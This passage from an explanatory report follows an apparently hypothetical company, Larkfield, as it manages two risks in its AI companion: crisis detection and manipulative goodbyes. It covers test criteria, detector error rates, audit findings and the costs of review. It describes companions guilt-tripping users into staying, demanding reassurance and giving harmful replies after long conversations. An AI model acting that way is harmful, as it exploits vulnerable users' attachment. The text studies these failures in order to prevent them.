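| Acceptance criteria | The detector finds at least 90% of crises in a test set, and at least 70% of those that users only hint at; no harmful reply in 300 scripted crises | No pressure in 600 test goodbyes; at most 5 pressuring replies in a monthly sample of 1,000 real ones |
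| Owner | Head of safety | Product manager |
| Who accepts the remaining risk | Chief executive | Chief executive |

Larkfield also has to define "harmful" and "pressure". To define "harmful", it uses a clinical benchmark developed mainly at the mental health company Spring Health. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to suicidal users. Its scoring guide covers whether the chatbot notices the possible risk, asks about it, guides the user to human care, talks supportively and keeps to the limits of an AI. The worst rating on each point is "high potential for harm", and Larkfield fails any conversation that gets this rating even once. A companion that gives a crisis number without clearly asking about the user's safety would therefore fail.

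Larkfield checks the companion's replies to goodbyes for the six tactics that De Freitas and colleagues coded: making users feel they are leaving too soon, hinting at something they will miss, implying that the companion will suffer, pressing for an answer, ignoring the goodbye, and refusing to let the user go.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which writes technical standards, has newer guidance that covers the relationship more broadly. Its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy in Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2024), or IEEE 7014, gives guidance for systems that imitate aspects of human empathy. The *Approved Draft Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), or IEEE 7014.1, extends it to general-purpose AI sold as companions or assistants. The subjects of IEEE 7014.1's 29 recommendations include dependency,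 manipulation, crises and intimate interaction, according to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*.

McStay (2026), in *Intimate Functionality*, lists some of the resulting measures. A company can explain at sign-up that the AI has only "weak empathy", meaning that it responds to emotions without feeling any, and repeat this during long sessions. It can also look for early signs of dependency and steer distressed users towards human help. McStay chaired the working group and can be expected to recommend its work, but Larkfield can specify these features and an auditor can look for them. Larkfield still has to decide what counts as an early sign of dependency.

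### The impact assessment entry

Larkfield's impact assessment has its own entry on goodbyes:

Larkfield's Entry 14 covers goodbyes and absence, which affect all users, especially those who are lonely or used to looking after others. Users can be expected to reply out of politeness, say goodbye several times, or stay because the companion seems upset. The possible effects are lost sleep, guilt, dependence, and less time with other people. There are about 1.15 million goodbyes a week. The benefit is that some users like a companion that seems sorry to see them go. Larkfield rates the likelihood 5 and will not count minutes after a goodbye as engagement.

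De Freitas and colleagues searched 20,810 conversations with the wellness app Flourish for 60 common farewell phrases and found that 11.5% of the conversations contained at least one. If Evenfall's users each have five conversations a week, that makes 10 million conversations a week, and at the same rate 1.15 million of them would include a goodbye.

The entry mentions people who look after others because *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) argues that when a companion acts distressed, the user feels an urge to care for it as well as an attachment to it, and both make leaving harder. The interviews in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* fit that account. One participant's companion constantly asked her to reassure him of her love. When another participant complained about being tired of studying, the companion turned the conversation to its own needs.

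These demands came mid-conversation, where a rule about goodbyes would not apply, so Larkfield bans claims of need from all messages. It tests replies to affectionate messages using categories from Kaffee and colleagues, such as replies that point the user towards other people.

### Ten controls

Larkfield's statement of applicability covers all 38 reference controls, ten of which matter most for the two risks. The control numbers follow NIST's crosswalk and the *Crosswalk* (2024) from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation.

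| Control | Measure | Evidence | Person responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.3.3 Reporting of concerns | Staff can report a worry to the head of safety or, anonymously, to a board member | Reports, replies and dates | Head of personnel |
| A.5.4 Impact on individuals | Assess each new feature with users who have lived through a crisis | Dated entries, including disagreements | Clinical lead |
| A.6.2.2 Requirements | Write rules for crises and goodbyes, each with a pass mark | Specification and its earlier versions | Product manager |
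| A.6.2.4 Verification and validation | Run 300 crisis tests and 600 goodbye tests before each release and after each change to the rented model | Results for the exact version in use | Head of testing |
| A.6.2.6 Operation and monitoring | Review alerts, search for missed crises, check 1,000 real goodbyes a month | Weekly counts and the decisions that followed | Head of safety |
| A.6.2.8 Event logs | Record the model version, the detector's score, what the user saw and what the reviewer decided | Logs for dates the auditor picks | Head of engineering |
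| A.8.2 Information for users | Explain that the companion has no feelings and that staff may read flagged messages | Screens, and a test of whether users understood them | Product manager |
| A.8.4 Communication of incidents | Decide in advance when to tell users, the insurer and authorities | Notices, with times | Head of legal affairs |
| A.9.4 Intended use | Offer companionship to adults, not therapy or emergency help | Terms, advertisements and character descriptions | Head of marketing |
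| A.10.3 Suppliers | Obtain 14 days' notice of changes to the rented model | Contract, notices and the tests that followed | Head of engineering |

To check the control on intended use, an auditor should compare Larkfield's terms with its advertisements. If an advertisement shows a tearful user at 3 a.m. and the words "always there for you", the company is inviting the use that its terms exclude.

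The control on information for users matters because many people misunderstand what they are talking to. McStay reports that in a 2025 survey of 1,009 British teenagers who used AI companions, nearly a quarter believed AI can feel.

Larkfield, like StackAware in its dealings with OpenAI, may be too small to get what it wants from its supplier. If it can't get 14 days' notice, it can instead send the model the same 50 messages every night and investigate when the answers change noticeably.

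### How many alerts are real

OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week. The same share of Evenfall's users would be 3,000 people. Larkfield's detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, meaning that it would flag 2,700 of them and miss 300. Its *specificity* is 99%, meaning that it would wrongly flag 1% of the other 1,997,000 users, or 19,970 people. Only about 12% of the 22,670 alerts would be correct. At three minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 1,134 hours a week, or about 28 full-time staff.

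Figures for real detectors show how much depends on the specificity. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested a crisis filter from their employer, Verily, on 1,800 simulated messages and on 794 messages from an outside collection. They also tested a general moderation filter from OpenAI. Applied to Evenfall's users, their results would mean roughly the following:

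| Detector | Crises found | Crises missed | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larkfield's (invented) | 2,700 | 300 | 19,970 | 12% | 28 |
| Verily's, on its own messages | 2,970 | 30 | 15,976 | 16% | 24 |
| Verily's, on outside messages | 2,946 | 54 | 281,577 | 1% | 356 |
| OpenAI's, on Verily's messages | 1,257 | 1,743 | 1,997 | 39% | 4 |

Verily's filter found almost as many crises in the outside messages, but its specificity fell from 99.2% to 85.9%. A company that sized its review team using the 99.2% figure would be more than 300 people short. OpenAI's filter would need only four reviewers because it would miss more than half of the crises. Nelson and colleagues conclude that even the best detectors need people to check their alerts when crises are rare.

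The rates must also refer to the right unit. Nelson and colleagues measured them per message, while Larkfield counts users per week. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of harmless messages, and its errors were independent, a user who sent 50 harmless messages in a week would have about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. An auditor who reads "99% specificity" in a risk file should ask whether the figure is per message, per conversation or per person.

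An average sensitivity can hide which people a detector misses. Suppose that 2,000 of the 3,000 people state their intent and 1,000 only hint at it. A detector that finds 98% of the first group and 74% of the second finds 2,700 in all, or 90%, but 260 of the 300 people it misses only hinted. *InvisibleBench* (2025) found a similar gap in four AI models, which on average detected 37% of explicit crises and 14% of masked ones, such as a remark about stockpiling pills. Newer models may do better, but the gap is a good reason for Larkfield to have a separate criterion for hints.

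### What 300 clean tests prove

Evenfall passes all 300 scripted crisis tests. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the tests rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence. The *rule of three* gives the same limit by dividing 3 by the number of tests when none fail. With 3,000 people in crisis each week, a 1% failure rate would mean 30 harmful responses a week. Larkfield would need 3,000 clean tests to lower the limit to 0.1%. For goodbyes, after 600 clean tests, the rate could still be 0.5%, or 5,750 pressured goodbyes a week.

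These limits hold only if the tests resemble real use. Scripted users say only what the script writer thought of. VERA-MH instead has an AI model play 100 invented people with different ages, histories and levels of suicide risk. Belli and colleagues recommend two conversations of up to 30 turns with each person. In May 2026, they estimated the cost at about $220. Ten of the 100 have no suicide risk and serve as a control group, so one run gives 180 conversations with someone at risk.

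Larkfield adds such a run to its own tests, using the finished companion because the companion's personality instructions could change how the rented model behaves. Larkfield also has to fill two gaps. VERA-MH examines only the chatbot's text, so it can't show whether the crisis card appeared. Each simulated conversation also starts with no memory of earlier ones, although memory is one of Evenfall's selling points. Larkfield therefore writes tests in which a user mentions on Monday that they are saving up pills and says on Friday that everything will soon be easier.

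Clinicians or AI judges can grade these conversations. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had both rate 90 conversations from an earlier version of VERA-MH. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and an AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism, so even a reliable grade may be for an unrealistic conversation.

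*aipsy-judge* (2026) is less encouraging about AI judges. Three models agreed well on whether a crisis was present, but much less on how well the chatbot had handled it. VERA-MH may get better agreement because it breaks the judgement into as many as 35 narrow, mostly yes-or-no questions. Larkfield has an AI judge grade first and clinicians regrade a random third.

### Looking for the crises the detector missed

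The 300 people the detector misses each week are hard to find afterwards because they make up about 1 in 6,600 of the nearly 2 million users it did not flag. If clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 unflagged users chosen at random, they would have a 14% chance of finding at least one.

*Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) used a more efficient method on Ash, a mental health chatbot made by the company that employs four of the paper's six authors. An AI judge screened 20,000 real conversations, four times each. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and Ash's own crisis classifier had missed, and confirmed that 80 were about suicide or self-harm. Ash had still offered crisis resources in 77 of them, because the chatbot can respond to a crisis even when the separate classifier misses it. It had not done so in the other three, which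 were about self-harm.

The real conversations contained language that a test writer would be unlikely to invent. One user had set up a private code of shapes and colours, in which black meant thinking intensely about self-harm and red meant being about to do it. The classifier did not flag later messages that used only the code.

Stamatis and colleagues also had clinicians read 600 conversations chosen at random. Six involved suicide or self-harm, and Ash had offered resources in all six. Using the rule of three, the researchers calculated that missed crises made up at most 0.5% of all conversations. That limit is correct, but six cases are too few to show how reliably Ash responds to people in crisis. A chatbot that failed 39% of people in crisis would still have a 5% chance of responding correctly to all six. Larkfield therefore reports failures as a share of crises, not of all conversations.

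It copies the rest of the method. Each month, a second AI judge with a lower threshold screens 20,000 conversations, and clinicians read those that only the second judge flagged.

### The audit

In stage 1, the auditors notice that the scope includes notifications but the test plan doesn't. Larkfield adds them to the plan before stage 2.

For the first risk, the auditors start from the supplier's record of changes to the rented model. They ask for the test results that followed each one:

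> *Major nonconformity.* Larkfield's test plan requires 300 crisis tests and 600 goodbye tests after every change to the rented model. The supplier changed the model on 9 March, 2 June and 17 August 2026. Larkfield ran neither set after any of these changes. *Requirements:* clause 8; controls A.6.2.4 and A.10.3.

The finding is major because for eight months Larkfield could not know whether it met its own criteria for its most serious risk. The 300 clean results were genuine, but they came from a model that users no longer had.

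Larkfield runs the tests at once. Seven of the 300 crisis conversations now contain a harmful reply, all after more than 40 messages. At that rate, about 70 users a week would get one. Larkfield changes the companion's instructions and repeats the tests until they produce no harmful replies. It also searches the event logs since March for users who may have received such replies, so it can offer them help. The problem arose because the supplier had sent its notices to an engineer who had left. Larkfield now sends them to a shared queue, and its software raises an alarm if the app runs on a model version without test results. The auditors come back after the next model change to check whether this works.

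For the second risk, they turn to complaints. Larkfield has 2,000 incident records from the past year, and the auditors read 20:

> Larkfield has a minor nonconformity with clause 10. Its procedure requires staff to record the cause of every incident. In 2 of 20 records, users complained that the companion had made them feel guilty for leaving. Staff closed both as "user preference" without recording a cause.

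Larkfield reopens the two records and checks the other 1,980. It finds 198 more with the same defect, so a tenth of all records are defective. Most of the defective records concern one notification, sent six hours after a goodbye, in which the companion asks whether it has done something wrong. Marketing withdraws the notification, and the support team removes "user preference" from the form. The auditors could now reasonably raise the grade to major, because 200 complaints never reached anyone who could act on them.

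The auditors could have missed this. If a tenth of the records are defective, the chance that a random sample of 20 contains none of them is 0.9^20, or about 12%. The auditors would have needed to sample 29 records to bring that chance below 5%. If only one record in a hundred were defective, a sample of 20 would miss the problem 82% of the time. Auditors can improve their chances by selecting some records by subject, such as every complaint that contains the word "goodbye" or "guilty".

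### A version that passes on paper

Suppose that Larkfield wanted the certificate but not the expense. It could write a complete set of documents around lax criteria:

| | Lax version | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Chat only, without notifications | A test account that stays open for a week after a goodbye |
| Crisis risk | Scores 10, below the threshold of 12, so management accepts it | Published thresholds |
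| Crisis tests | 50 single messages that state the intent outright, with a pass mark of 80% | Clinical review of the tests; an independent run of VERA-MH |
| Goodbyes | No pressure, because users can always close the app | 200 scripted goodbyes, with an outsider coding the replies |
| Monitoring | No action while complaints stay below 2,000 a week | Outside clinicians who read a sample of conversations |

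A good auditor would ask why the company left a risk of death untreated, and might press for an answer. But the company could point to its criteria, and no clause rules out 50 tests as too few or 80% as too low. The auditor would have a stronger basis for objecting where a law requires a crisis protocol. Otherwise, both versions of Evenfall could hold the same certificate, even if the detector in the lax version found only 60% of real crises and missed 1,200 people a week instead of 300.

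Besides the certificate, the insurer can ask for a contract that requires Larkfield to publish its thresholds. The lax version of Larkfield would then have to tell its customers that it accepts harmful replies to one in five people in crisis, and few companies would agree to that. But a published threshold of 1% would mean little if Larkfield could choose easy tests.

Outside clinicians can deal with that problem. They would see at once that all 50 test messages state the intent outright and that none of the conversations is long. They should report to the insurer or to Larkfield's board, because a product manager with a launch date to meet has reasons to overrule them.

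Product tests by outsiders are the hardest checks to satisfy with paperwork. The insurer could open 200 accounts, say goodbye to the chatbot from each, and count the replies that pressure the user to stay, much as researchers have already done. A run of VERA-MH costs less than hiring an auditor for a day. But Belli and colleagues warn that its invented users are public, so a company could train its chatbot to do well with them, and that a company reporting its own results could pick the best ones. The insurer should therefore have someone else run the test, without notice and with some new invented users. Even a good result would cover only the conversations tested, and Bentley and colleagues write that nobody should misuse VERA-MH as a "comprehensive certification".

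### What the controls cost

The stricter version of Evenfall intrudes on far more people than it helps. It raises 19,970 false alarms a week, or more than a million a year, and after each one a stranger reads part of an intimate chat by someone who was not in crisis. To limit the intrusion, Larkfield shows reviewers only the flagged message and the ten before it, hides the user's name and records who read what.

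These limits also make the reviewers' judgements worse. Past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable signs of future risk, according to *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026). A user may have mentioned an attempt three months ago, long before the ten messages that reviewers see by default. As a compromise, Larkfield lets reviewers open older messages if they give a written reason, but they will sometimes miss relevant history and sometimes read older messages unnecessarily.

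The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Showing someone a card with a phone number they don't need is a small annoyance, but an unneeded police visit can be frightening or worse. Saltz and Leibowicz report that forced rescue can be especially dangerous for minorities at higher risk of police violence. Some people avoid crisis lines because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. If Larkfield's reviewers wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms and called the emergency services each time, about 200 people a week would get an unneeded visit.

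An alert can correctly identify a user as being at high risk without predicting a suicide. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of a hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years. Larkfield's reviewers therefore offer a conversation with a trained counsellor first, and call the emergency services only if the user describes an attempt in progress or the law requires it.

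The work also places a burden on the reviewers. With 28 reviewers, each reads about 160 alerts a day, including about 19 from people who are actually in crisis. Bentley and colleagues gave the clinicians in their study a debriefing and access to mental health support, even though the conversations were simulated. Larkfield's reviewers read real conversations every working day and need at least as much support. If Larkfield limits each person to four hours of reading a day, it needs 57 reviewers, equivalent to more than half its present workforce.

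A second automatic filter would make the reviewers' work more bearable. Suppose it removed 80% of the false alarms but also 5% of the real ones. That would leave 6,559 alerts a week, 39% of them real, which eight full-time reviewers could read. But nobody would read the messages of another 135 people in crisis each week, although the app would still show them the crisis card. If Larkfield decides that this trade-off is fair, the chief executive should sign it as an accepted risk, with the number 135 in the record.
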